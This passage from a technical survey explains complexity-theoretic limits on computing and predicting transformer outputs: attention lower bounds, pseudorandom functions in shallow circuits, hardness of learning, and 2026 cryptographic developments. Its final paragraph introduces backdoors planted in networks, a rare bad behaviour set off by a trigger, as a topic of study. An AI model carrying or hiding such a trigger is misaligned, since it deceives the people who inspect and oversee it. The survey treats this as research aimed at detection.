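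At each position, softmax divides by a sum of n exponentials. If no pair of vectors shares t coordinates, every sum is at most n·exp(C(t−1)). If some pair does, at least one sum is exp(Ct) or more, which exceeds that bound whenever exp(C) is greater than n. For a million vectors, this means C above 13.8. With C that large, we can quickly tell from the n sums whether such a pair exists, so an algorithm that computed them in n^1.9 steps would refute the conjecture. The argument extends to softmax attention, even if every output may be off by a fixed percentage.

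The constant C controls how sharply the head concentrates on its best match. Engineers describe this sharpness with a temperature, a number that divides every score. The proof requires a temperature low enough that one matching key outweighs all the others combined.

### When attention is cheap

At a high temperature, all the scores are close to 0, where exp(x) is close to 1 + x. The sum of exp(q·kⱼ)vⱼ over all positions j is then close to Σⱼ vⱼ + (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q. Neither of these two sums over j depends on the query q, so a program can compute both once and use them for every position, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of positions n.

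Larger scores need more terms of the series. For a score of 5, the exponential is 148, but the terms up to x³ add up to only 39. With 128 entries per query, the program has to store about 8,000 totals for terms up to x², 366,000 for terms up to x³ and 12 million for terms up to x⁴. On a million-token prompt, the x⁴ version has more totals than there are tokens, so it saves nothing.

Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, cite a threshold that Alman and Song proved in 2023 for heads whose query and key vectors have about log n entries. If these entries grow more slowly than √(log n), attention takes only slightly more than n steps. Once they reach that size, it takes nearly n² steps, assuming a hypothesis about logical formulas that implies the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. Alman and Song divide each score by the number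 of entries, so their threshold corresponds to scores of about log n. Gupta and colleagues don't divide, so entries of constant size can already produce scores of about log n, and they prove the quadratic bound for that case too.

They also give an algorithm that works at any temperature if d, the number of entries per vector, is constant. For d = 1, it sorts the keys and ignores those that score far below the best one, since they contribute almost nothing. The remaining keys form an unbroken stretch of the sorted list, and their scores span a range narrow enough for a short polynomial to approximate their exponentials. Stored running totals then give the sums over the stretch. With more entries, the relevant keys lie on one side of a line or a plane, and summing over them takes longer. The algorithm takes about n^(2−1/d) steps for n tokens. For 64 entries and a million tokens, n^(1/64) is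 only 1.24, so it reduces the number of steps by at most 20% before overhead.

The quadratic bound applies once the number of entries grows with n, however slowly. Gupta and colleagues proved this for an extremely slow rate of growth, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) extends it to every rate, assuming the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture for randomised algorithms.

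### Many heads and many layers

Solving many problems together sometimes takes fewer steps than solving them one at a time. Multiplying an N × N matrix by N vectors one at a time takes about N³ steps, but placing the vectors side by side gives a single matrix product, which faster methods can compute. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer with L layers of H heads allows a similar saving on N tokens. Computing each head separately takes about L·H·N² steps when the token vectors are short. The earlier bounds ruled out only algorithms that take fewer than about N² + L·H·N steps.

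They prove that no substantial saving is possible if the 3-OV conjecture holds. The proof starts from three lists. A and B have N vectors each, and C has one vector for each of the L·H heads. The question is whether some triple, with one vector from each list, has no coordinate where all three are 1. The transformer works as follows:

1. Token i holds the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ side by side, then the number 1, then an empty slot. One extra token holds zeros, then the number 2, then an empty slot.
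2. Each head has its own vector c from list C built into its weights. Its query is −aᵢ. Its key is bⱼ with a 0 in every coordinate where c is 0.
3. The score of position j for position i is therefore minus the number of coordinates where aᵢ, bⱼ and c are all 1. An orthogonal triple scores 0, and so does the extra token. Everything else scores −1 or lower.
4. The head averages the numbers 1 and 2 over the positions it attends to, and adds the result to the slot.

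Multiplying the queries by a factor proportional to log(N·L·H) makes softmax put almost all its weight on the positions that score 0.

Suppose a = 110, c = 101, and list B contains 011 and 110. The key for 011 becomes 001, which has no 1 in common with a, so it scores 0. The key for 110 becomes 100, which scores −1. The extra token also scores 0, so the head averages its 2 with the 1 from the token for 011 and adds 1.5 to the slot. If 011 were missing from the list, only the extra token would score 0, and the head would add 2.

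If there is no orthogonal triple, every slot equals 2·L·H. A triple lowers at least one slot by at least 0.5, so a program can tell whether one exists by checking for a slot below 2·L·H. An algorithm that ran every such transformer in L·H·N^1.9 steps would solve the three-list problem in the same time, which the conjecture rules out.

The theorem covers algorithms whose outputs are off by up to 1/(10N). If the program checked the slots one by one, an error of 0.2 would also be harmless, but even that limit is strict compared with the arithmetic of deployed models. With 80 layers of 64 heads, the slots hold values of about 10,240. Near that value, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 64, so a model that kept its running sum in this format would lose the difference itself.

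No head changes the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ, so every layer has access to the same information. The 80 layers are therefore equivalent to one layer with 80 times as many heads. The bound measures total work, and running the layers in sequence adds nothing to it.

The number of steps a transformer runs also limits what it can compute. Running one in the standard way takes about L·H·m·N² steps, where m is the number of entries in each head's vectors. Under the conjecture, solving the problem for three lists of N vectors takes about N³ steps. A transformer whose L·H·m is far below N therefore can't solve it, if the transformer's other parts take little time. With 5,120 heads in total and 128 entries per vector, L·H·m is about 655,000, so the limit matters only for prompts longer than about 655,000 tokens, ignoring smaller factors.

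### Vectors as wide as the prompt

If the vectors have as many entries as the prompt has tokens, the cost of a head comes mainly from multiplying N × N matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power for which about N^ω arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two such matrices. Computing every head separately then takes about L·H·N^ω operations. Saha and colleagues prove that this is the minimum if ω is greater than 2. The proof uses no unproved hardness conjecture, but it applies only to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply or divide real numbers, or take an exponential or a logarithm.

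A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so its output contains only the sum of the separate products. To recover each product, the proof uses Baur and Strassen's 1983 theorem that if a circuit computes a single number, a circuit only a constant factor larger computes that number's derivatives with respect to all the inputs. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, depends on the same fact.

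Suppose a circuit computes F = exp(x + s) + exp(y + t), with s and t set to 0. Its output is the sum exp(x) + exp(y), but its derivatives with respect to s and t are exp(x) and exp(y), so taking their logarithms recovers x and y. In the proof, x and y stand for entries of matrix products, and the transformer computes the sum over all the entries of L·H products. A circuit for the transformer therefore yields a circuit of similar size for all the products. An older inequality implies that computing L·H independent products takes about L·H·N^ω ordinary arithmetic operations.

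The exponential and logarithm gates don't provide a shortcut. Saha and colleagues show this by replacing each one with a few ordinary gates that track only the constant, linear and quadratic parts of its output. These parts are enough to compute a matrix product, because its entries are quadratic in the inputs.

When their paper appeared in March 2026, nobody knew whether ω was greater than 2. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, which matches an upper bound from its October results. Aaronson had not expected a proof of ω > 2 to be much easier than one of P ≠ NP. The second bound is now about L·H·N^(9/4) operations, with no condition on ω.

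*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that, for every n ≥ 2, an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The computer-checked version covers circuits without division, which have the same exponent over the real numbers. For n = 10,000, the bound is 500 million, while the textbook method takes a trillion multiplications, so the bound doesn't rule out a method that uses 2,000 times fewer.

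The bound also doesn't cover ordinary programs, which can look up stored answers. In language models, each head's vectors usually have far fewer entries than a long prompt has tokens. Gemma 3 1B has 256 entries per head and accepts up to 32,768 tokens, so the bound for short vectors fits better.

### After the refutation of SETH

Until October 2026, the main evidence for the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of 0s and 1s makes every clause true in a formula such as (x₁ OR y₁) AND (NOT x₁ OR y₂) AND (x₂ OR NOT y₁). Trying all choices for v variables takes 2^v attempts. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k at which no algorithm can solve the problem in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

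The reduction to Orthogonal Vectors splits the variables into two halves. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) illustrates it with the formula above. Each choice of values for one half becomes a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 1 if that choice leaves the clause unsatisfied and 0 otherwise. Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 leaves only the first clause unsatisfied, which gives 100. Setting y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 satisfies only the first clause, which gives 011. These vectors are orthogonal, so the two choices together satisfy the formula. With v variables, each half gives a list of n = 2^(v/2) vectors. An algorithm that solves Orthogonal Vectors in n^(2−ε) steps would decide whether a formula is satisfiable in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps, which would refute SETH.

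OpenAI refuted SETH differently, by working directly on the formulas. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(O(v·log log v/√(log v))) for any fixed clause length. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

The reduction turns formulas into lists of vectors, not the other way round, so a fast algorithm for formulas doesn't give one for Orthogonal Vectors. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) says that the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is still open even for two lists, and that nobody has turned the new algorithms into faster ones for k-OV. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* notes that the proofs about attention use Orthogonal Vectors as an intermediate step, so they still hold if we assume only that conjecture.

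However, the case for the conjecture is now weaker. Fischer's algorithm refutes the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which had been evidence that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for longer vectors, and it speeds up some variants of the problem. Algebraic algorithms also refuted several other long-standing hypotheses in the same weeks.

Some support remains, because the version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Zhou starts from a hypothesis about clauses with about log v variables and derives a near-quadratic bound for vectors with slightly more than (log n)² coordinates (about 400 for a million vectors). This result is weaker than the usual conjecture, which applies to vectors with only c·log n coordinates.

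The refutation also has no effect on formulas of practical size. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof. For formulas with at most a fixed number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a faster running time than trying every assignment only if the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. The bounds on attention also describe only how running time grows as the input gets longer.

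### A proof for circuits that cannot count

Chukhin proves the k-OV conjecture for AC0 circuits, which have no majority gates. For every fixed depth and every ε > 0, such a circuit needs at least n^(k−ε) gates when the lists are long enough and the number of coordinates, d, is a sufficiently high power of log n. A depth-three AC0 circuit can do exhaustive search with about n^k·d gates, so no AC0 circuit can do much better than exhaustive search.

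The proof starts from a different search problem. A hypergraph is a set of points in which some groups of r points are connected, and a hyperclique is a set of points in which every group of r is connected. Chukhin hides a large hyperclique at a random place in a random hypergraph. Each input bit concerns only r points, but the output depends on all the points of the hidden hyperclique. Some gates must therefore combine information about a few of these points into information about many. Any one gate rarely does this because its wiring doesn't depend on where the hyperclique is. The circuit therefore needs many gates. A reduction by Choudhury and colleagues extends this lower bound to k-OV.

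A single attention head can solve the two-list problem by the method above, without the vector c. This implies, without relying on unproven assumptions, that an AC0 circuit needs nearly n² gates to compute such a head's outputs on n tokens, even to within an error of 0.2, if the vectors are long enough for Chukhin's theorem. The result doesn't extend to circuits with majority gates, or to ordinary programs that take many steps in sequence.

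### From running a transformer to predicting one

Saha and colleagues require a single algorithm that handles every transformer and every input. In their first proof, lists A and B are in the prompt, but list C is in the weights. A predictor for one fixed network can therefore process C in advance. For example, it could build a table that records, for every possible vector of d coordinates, whether C contains a vector orthogonal to it. Then, for each pair aᵢ and bⱼ, it would form the vector that has a 1 wherever both do and look it up in the table. It would need about N² lookups to decide whether an orthogonal triple exists, however many heads the network has.

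The table has 2^d entries, or about 17 billion for 34 coordinates, and doubles in size with each added coordinate. When d is c·log N, the size is N^c, which is polynomial in N. The proof therefore doesn't establish the factor L·H for a predictor that can prepare for one network. The bound for wide vectors is similarly limited because it concerns circuits that take the weights as inputs and must be correct for all weights.

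The factor N² is harder to avoid. In the two-list version, the weights only copy numbers, and the whole problem is in the prompt. Suppose that N⁵ steps of preparation let a predictor handle any N-token prompt in N^1.9 steps. A problem with N³ vectors in each list could then be solved by cutting each list into N² blocks of N vectors and running the predictor on every pair of blocks. The N⁴ runs would take N^5.9 steps, and the N⁵ steps of preparation would add little. Since there are N⁶ pairs of vectors, this would refute the conjecture. The same argument works for any polynomial amount of preparation.

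These bounds apply to computing the outputs at all N positions, but a language model needs the scores only at the last one. Adding a second layer extends the bounds to this case, because the last position can attend to any earlier position where the first layer found a match. So if the conjecture holds, then for some two-layer transformers with very simple weights, no algorithm can predict the next token on every prompt in much less than N² steps. The constructions allow a token to be any vector, whereas a language model has a fixed vocabulary and would first have to assemble the vectors from several tokens.

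These results apply to the hardest prompts. On two lists of a million random vectors with 200 coordinates, a given pair is orthogonal with probability (3/4)^200, or about 10⁻²⁵, so the chance that any of the 10¹² pairs is orthogonal is about one in 10¹³. A predictor that always answers "no match" on such lists needs no computation and is almost never wrong.

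## Cryptographic constructions: shallow circuits that look random

Reductions show only that some prompts are hard. Cryptographers need functions that are hard to predict on typical inputs, and they have built some from constant-depth circuits. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some networks with a fixed number of layers have outputs that nobody can predict from examples, even with far more computation than a forward pass takes.

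### The distinguishing game

A pseudorandom function F takes a secret key k and an input x. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, who introduced the idea in the 1980s, defined its security through a game between a referee and an observer:

1. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee picks a random key k and answers each question x with F(k, x). On tails, the referee answers each new question with fresh random bits, and repeats the earlier answer if a question comes up again.
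2. The observer asks as many questions as time allows, and may use earlier answers to choose later questions.
3. The observer guesses how the coin fell.

The observer knows the algorithm for F but not the key. A blind guess is right half the time. F is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time observer can beat those odds by more than a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c.

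An observer with a good predictor would win this game. Suppose F outputs one bit, and a predictor that has seen some of its outputs gets 60% of new ones right. The observer tests the predictor on 1,000 new questions. The predictor will get about 600 right if the answers come from F and about 500 if they are random, a gap much larger than the standard deviation of about 16. A pseudorandom function therefore has no efficient black-box predictor that does noticeably better than guessing.

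*Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) also describes weak pseudorandom functions, where the observer sees outputs only on random inputs. Nobody can learn to predict such a function from random samples, but someone who can choose the inputs might still predict it.

With unlimited time, anyone can predict either kind by trying every key until one fits the examples, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

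### Multiplying secret numbers

Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 in 1997. One of them uses a public prime P and a public number g whose powers, after division by P, repeat with a prime period Q. The key is a list of secret numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ between 1 and Q − 1. For an input of n bits, the function multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ whose bit xᵢ is 1, and raises g to the result:

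F(x) = g^(a₀ · product of the aᵢ with xᵢ = 1) mod P

Take P = 23 and g = 2 as a small example. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so Q = 11 and only the exponent's remainder modulo 11 matters. Let the key be a₀ = 3, a₁ = 5, a₂ = 7, a₃ = 4. For the input 101, the exponent is a₀ × a₁ × a₃ = 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11, and 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23.

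| Input | Exponent mod 11 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 8 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 10 | 12 |
| 011 | 7 | 13 |
| 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 101 | 5 | 9 |
| 110 | 6 | 18 |
| 111 | 2 | 4 |

Changing the last bit from 0 to 1 always multiplies the exponent by 4, modulo 11, so anyone who could see the exponents for 000, 001 and 100 could work out the one for 101. The pattern is not visible in the corresponding outputs, 8, 2 and 16. With only 11 powers, an observer can still list them all and look up the exponents. Recovering an exponent from an output is the discrete logarithm problem, and no efficient classical algorithm for it is publicly known when the prime has several hundred digits.

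The security proof relies on a stronger assumption, called decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH). Under DDH, someone who sees g^a and g^b cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. Naor and Reingold proved that any efficient observer who wins the game against their function could be used to break DDH. They also gave a similar function whose security is based on the difficulty of factoring.

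The function is in TC0 because TC0 circuits can do the long products and divisions it needs. Once the key is fixed, the circuit works as follows:

1. For each i, it selects aᵢ if xᵢ is 1, and the number 1 otherwise.
2. It multiplies a₀ and the n selected numbers in constant depth.
3. It divides by Q and keeps the remainder e.
4. It multiplies together stored powers of g, one for each 1 in the binary form of e. In the toy case the stored powers g, g², g⁴ and g⁸ are 2, 4, 16 and 3. Since 5 is 101 in binary, the circuit computes 2 × 16 = 32.
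5. It divides by P and keeps the remainder.

Computing the stored powers means squaring g repeatedly, and nobody knows how to do that in a few parallel steps. But the powers don't depend on the input, so whoever creates the key computes them once.

### What this implies for networks

London and Kanade's construction turns any such circuit into a transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and enough pause tokens, and makes the key part of the network's parameters. So if DDH holds, there are constant-depth transformers that no polynomial-time black-box predictor can predict. Even a predictor that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than the pass itself, fails once n is large enough.

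Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove a similar theorem for feed-forward networks in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. Their learner can query the network on any input. If DDH or a comparable lattice assumption holds, no efficient learner of this kind can bring its average squared error below a certain constant for every network of some constant depth.

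None of this gives a lower bound for white-box prediction. Someone with the weights has the key, though perhaps in an unfamiliar format, and can get any output by running the pass. They may also be able to get it with much less work. Ding and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Ishai, Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Sahai that any pseudorandom function can be converted into one whose circuits have size proportional to the input length. The converted function first compresses a long input to a short string, then applies the original function to that string. A transformer that computed the converted function with standard attention would still score every pair of tokens, so someone who knew the key could predict its output with a fraction of the computation.

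Properties over all inputs can also be easy to predict. If a pseudorandom function outputs one bit, close to half of its outputs must be 1s, because otherwise an observer could distinguish it from a random function by counting them. A predictor can therefore estimate the average output as one half without running the network, but this estimate can't be used to detect a hidden behaviour that occurs on very few inputs.

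The theorems don't show that gradient descent finds such networks, only that someone who knows the key could set the weights. If a network trained on examples of a pseudorandom function without the key could predict new outputs, the training program would itself be an efficient black-box predictor, which the definition rules out. Training on other data might produce a function that looks random to outsiders, but no theorem here proves that it does.

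### Networks that cannot count are easier to learn

Circuits in AC0 have no majority gates, and Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed in 1993 that this makes them much more predictable. Their proof writes a function as a weighted sum of parities. Let s₁ be +1 if the first bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1, and define s₂ in the same way for the second bit. Then

x₁ AND x₂ = ¼ · (1 − s₁ − s₂ + s₁s₂).

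Every function of n bits has exactly one such expansion, and the degree of a term is the number of bits it involves. For an AC0 circuit, terms of degree above a certain power of log n have almost no weight. Dropping them leaves a low-degree polynomial that is close to the function on nearly all inputs. The proof fixes most of the input bits at random, as does the proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

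A learner can find the polynomial from random examples. The weight of a term is the average, over all inputs, of the function's output times that term, so the learner can estimate every weight from the same sample. It then adds up the estimated terms and predicts 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the total.

The learner's running time depends on the number of terms. With 100 input bits, there are 166,751 terms of degree up to 3 but about 19 trillion of degree up to 10. For AC0 circuits in general, the learner takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning n^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) cites a 1993 result by Kharitonov that, under a strong assumption about factoring, polynomial time is not enough to learn AC0 circuits of some constant depth.

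An observer who can choose the inputs can tell an AC0 circuit from a random function in polynomial time. The observer picks a random input, flips one random bit and checks whether the output changes. A random function's output changes half the time. An AC0 circuit's output changes with probability at most (log n)^k/n for some constant k, so AC0 contains no pseudorandom functions in the full sense.

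The precision of a transformer therefore affects how well a black-box predictor can do. A constant-depth network with constant precision is in AC0, so its outputs on uniformly random inputs are learnable in quasi-polynomial time. If its precision grows with log n, the network can compute a pseudorandom function.

This contrast matters little for a deployed model, because ordinary text is far from uniformly random and the bound on the degree grows quickly with circuit depth. For a million input bits, (log n)⁵ is about 3.2 million. A degree bound larger than the number of bits lets the polynomial include every term, so the theorem gives no saving.

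Adding parity gates instead of majority gates may also let constant-depth circuits compute pseudorandom functions. Ding and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Ball and others for such a function, using AND, OR, NOT and parity gates, but its security is still a conjecture.

### Functions from lattices

Peter Shor's quantum algorithms factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so someone with a large quantum computer could predict Naor and Reingold's functions. Cryptographers have therefore looked for replacements based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, formed by adding integer multiples of a set of basis vectors. Finding short vectors in a lattice appears to be hard even for quantum computers.

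Most constructions start from a problem called learning with errors (LWE). If the secret is (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17, the public vector (4, 9) gives 4 × 3 + 9 × 5 = 57, which reduces to 6. Two such equations are enough to find the secret with school algebra. LWE adds a small random error to each result, which might turn the 6 into a 7. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the secret.

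A function can't add fresh noise because it must always give the same output for the same input. In 2012 Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen replaced the noise with rounding, a variant called learning with rounding. The rounded output might show only which of four equal ranges contains the 6. They used this variant to build a lattice counterpart of the Naor–Reingold function, which multiplies secret polynomials chosen by the input bits and rounds the product. The counterpart is in TC0, but its security depends on Ring-LWE, a version of the problem with extra algebraic structure, and on errors that are extremely small compared with the modulus.

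Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, posted in November, does without the extra structure. The key s is a list of N numbers modulo a prime q, and the input M is a table of numbers with d rows and N columns. To evaluate the function:

1. Multiply each row of M by s, modulo q, to get d numbers.
2. Combine these numbers using a fixed public matrix, which mostly takes differences between neighbours.
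3. Divide each result by q and round down.
4. Add up the rounded numbers modulo q.

In a toy case with q = 3 and d = 3, step 2 turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₁ + x₃, x₂ − x₁ + x₃, x₃ − x₂). With the key (1, 2) and input rows (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), step 1 gives (2, 1, 2), step 2 gives (4, 1, 1), step 3 gives (1, 0, 0), and the output is 1. Each step is a sum, a division or a comparison of short numbers, so the whole calculation is in TC0.

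The theorem concerns two problems on N-dimensional lattices, each to be solved within a factor of roughly q: estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector, and finding N short, linearly independent vectors. If an efficient quantum algorithm could distinguish the function's outputs from random numbers, given polynomially many random examples, then efficient quantum algorithms could solve both problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. If no such algorithms exist for these problems, the function is a weak pseudorandom function. This reduction has a computer-checked proof.

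Qian's theorem doesn't cover an observer who chooses the inputs. It also needs very large parameters. The prime q grows roughly as N⁶⁴, which loosens the approximation factor and makes the lattice problems easier, so the theorem relies on a stronger assumption than it would with a small q. Even for a key of two numbers, the formulas give an input table with more than 10¹⁰¹ entries. Qian expects a finer analysis to reduce these sizes.

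The known constructions trade weaker assumptions against depth or against the observer's freedom:

| Assumption | Class | Inputs the observer may see |
|---|---|---|
| DDH, or factoring | TC0 | Chosen |
| Ring-LWE with extremely small errors | TC0 | Chosen |
| Hardness of general lattice problems (Qian) | TC0 | Random only |
| Ordinary LWE (Ding and colleagues) | NC1 | Chosen |
| Computational Diffie–Hellman (Ding and colleagues) | NC1 | Chosen |

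The computational Diffie–Hellman assumption is only that nobody can efficiently compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b, which is weaker than DDH. Ding and colleagues build their functions with a general method that turns weak pseudorandom functions into full ones. The method needs a circuit whose depth grows with log n, so it does not show that the resulting functions are in TC0, and a single pass might not be able to compute them.

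### Two hidden layers are enough

Cryptographic constructions also show that much smaller networks are hard to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the standard framework, which is Leslie Valiant's. A learner receives random inputs with their correct outputs and must produce an efficient program, of any form, that is accurate on new inputs from the same distribution. A proof that learning is hard therefore rules out every efficient predictor built from random examples, not just those that reconstruct the network.

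Daniely and Vardi proved this kind of hardness for networks with three hidden layers and normally distributed inputs. They assumed that some circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

Chen and colleagues showed that networks with two hidden layers, fewer than in earlier results, can be hard to learn, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. The main difficulty is that cryptographic functions take bits, while the network's inputs are real numbers. The network can convert each number to a bit by checking its sign, but the sign jumps at zero and the network's output has to vary continuously. Their network therefore replaces the jump with a steep ramp and suppresses its output when an input lands on the ramp. Someone with examples of the cryptographic function can then generate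 matching examples for the network, so an efficient algorithm for learning the network could be used to attack learning with rounding.

They also prove, without a cryptographic assumption, a limit on algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, including gradient descent with added noise. To reach a small enough error on every such network, these algorithms need more than polynomially many averages, or extremely accurate ones. Daniely and Vardi point out that this model excludes ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. The cryptographic result applies to ordinary stochastic gradient descent as well.

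Qian's function gives another family with two hidden layers, this time for inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid. The first layer does the rounding, and the second reduces the sum modulo q. The outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing one half gives an average squared error of about 1/12. A learner that reliably reduced this error to 1/100 for every key would solve the lattice problems. A number of examples proportional to N is enough to identify the key by exhaustive search, so the obstacle is computation rather than lack of data.

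Networks with one hidden layer are easier to learn. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm that efficiently learns any such network if it can choose its queries. The depth at which learning from chosen queries becomes hard is still unknown. Chen and colleagues connect this question to another open one, which is how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

Under all these theorems, a learner must fail on some networks in the family, but not necessarily on typical ones. Daniely and Vardi showed in 2020 that learning can stay hard when the weights of a network with one hidden layer are drawn from certain natural random distributions, but their result allows the input distribution to be unfavourable to the learner. None of these results shows that networks with trained weights are hard to learn.

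### The natural-proofs barrier

Pseudorandom functions in TC0 also help to explain why nobody can prove that TC0 is smaller than NC1. A typical lower-bound proof finds a property that some function has and that no function in the circuit class has. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof natural if the property meets two further conditions:

- A random function has the property with a reasonable probability.
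- An algorithm can check for the property, given the function's full table of outputs, in time polynomial in the size of the table.

The proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity is natural. It uses the property that fixing most of a function's input bits never makes the function constant. Random functions also have this property, and a program can check for it using the function's truth table.

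A natural proof against TC0 would let an observer win the distinguishing game. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits. The observer fixes 980 of them, asks for the outputs on all of the roughly one million settings of the other 20, and checks whether the resulting table has the property used in the proof. The table often has the property if the outputs are random, but never if they come from a function in TC0. In general, the number of free bits has to grow as a small power of the input length n, so the attack takes about 2^(n^ε) steps for some small ε. If TC0 contains a pseudorandom function that withstands attacks of that length, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomially many gates in constant-depth threshold circuits.

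The same weakness in AC0 circuits yields both a lower bound and a learning algorithm. If TC0 contains strong enough pseudorandom functions, neither can be obtained for TC0 in the same way.

The barrier doesn't rule out other kinds of proof. Shannon's counting argument avoids it because nobody knows an efficient way to check from a function's truth table that the function needs a large circuit. Allender's theorem about the permanent avoids it by using uniformity, which can't be determined from a truth table.

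### The state of the assumptions in December 2026

AI systems contributed to several new attacks on cryptographic problems in the autumn of 2026. An attack matters for black-box prediction only if it runs in polynomial time, since a slower one doesn't contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function.

The most prominent result affects Ring-LWE. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, it takes about n^(O(log n)) steps when the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. Because this running time is quasi-polynomial, the attack doesn't strictly refute the assumption that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm exists, but it shows that Ring-LWE is much weaker against quantum computers than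 cryptographers had believed.

The attack is useless at practical sizes. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks ignore the algebraic structure. The new attack exploits that structure, but only when the structured components are extremely large.

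Classical attacks on structured lattices have also improved slightly, in separate work building on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, finds that its attack would beat existing methods only at astronomical sizes. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives algorithms that take 2^(O(n/ln ln n)) steps when the secrets and errors are small. The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,000 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000.

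Anthropic reported no improved attack, classical or quantum, on general lattices, the kind Qian's theorem depends on. CIRG considers that the other findings strengthen the theory behind these lattices. Two earlier claims of polynomial-time quantum attacks failed. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that Chen withdrew one in April 2024, after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in its ninth step. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers refuted the other in August 2026 by proving that the algorithm itself cannot work.

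The case for DDH has weakened somewhat. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum posted a classical algorithm in late October that computes discrete logarithms in subexponential time on elliptic curves, one of the settings in which cryptographers use DDH. Subexponential algorithms for the version with powers modulo a prime, as in the toy example, have existed for decades. No one has published a polynomial-time classical attack on the Naor–Reingold function.

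These results also leave the natural-proofs barrier in place. The property test in a natural proof runs on a classical computer, so quantum attacks don't weaken the barrier. The new classical attacks on structured lattices don't weaken it either, because they take far longer than 2^(n^ε) steps for small ε.

On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but they saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that one such discovery is valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If that discovery turned out to be a polynomial-time attack on discrete logarithms, the Naor–Reingold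 function based on DDH would become predictable. Qian's function would be unaffected unless the attack also worked on general lattices.

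## Planted backdoors: shallow networks that hide a rare behaviour

Pseudorandom functions are unpredictable on almost every input, but someone inspecting a network is more likely to worry that it behaves well on almost every input and badly on a few. A person who builds or trains the network can plant the bad behaviour on purpose. Researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and an input that sets it off a trigger.

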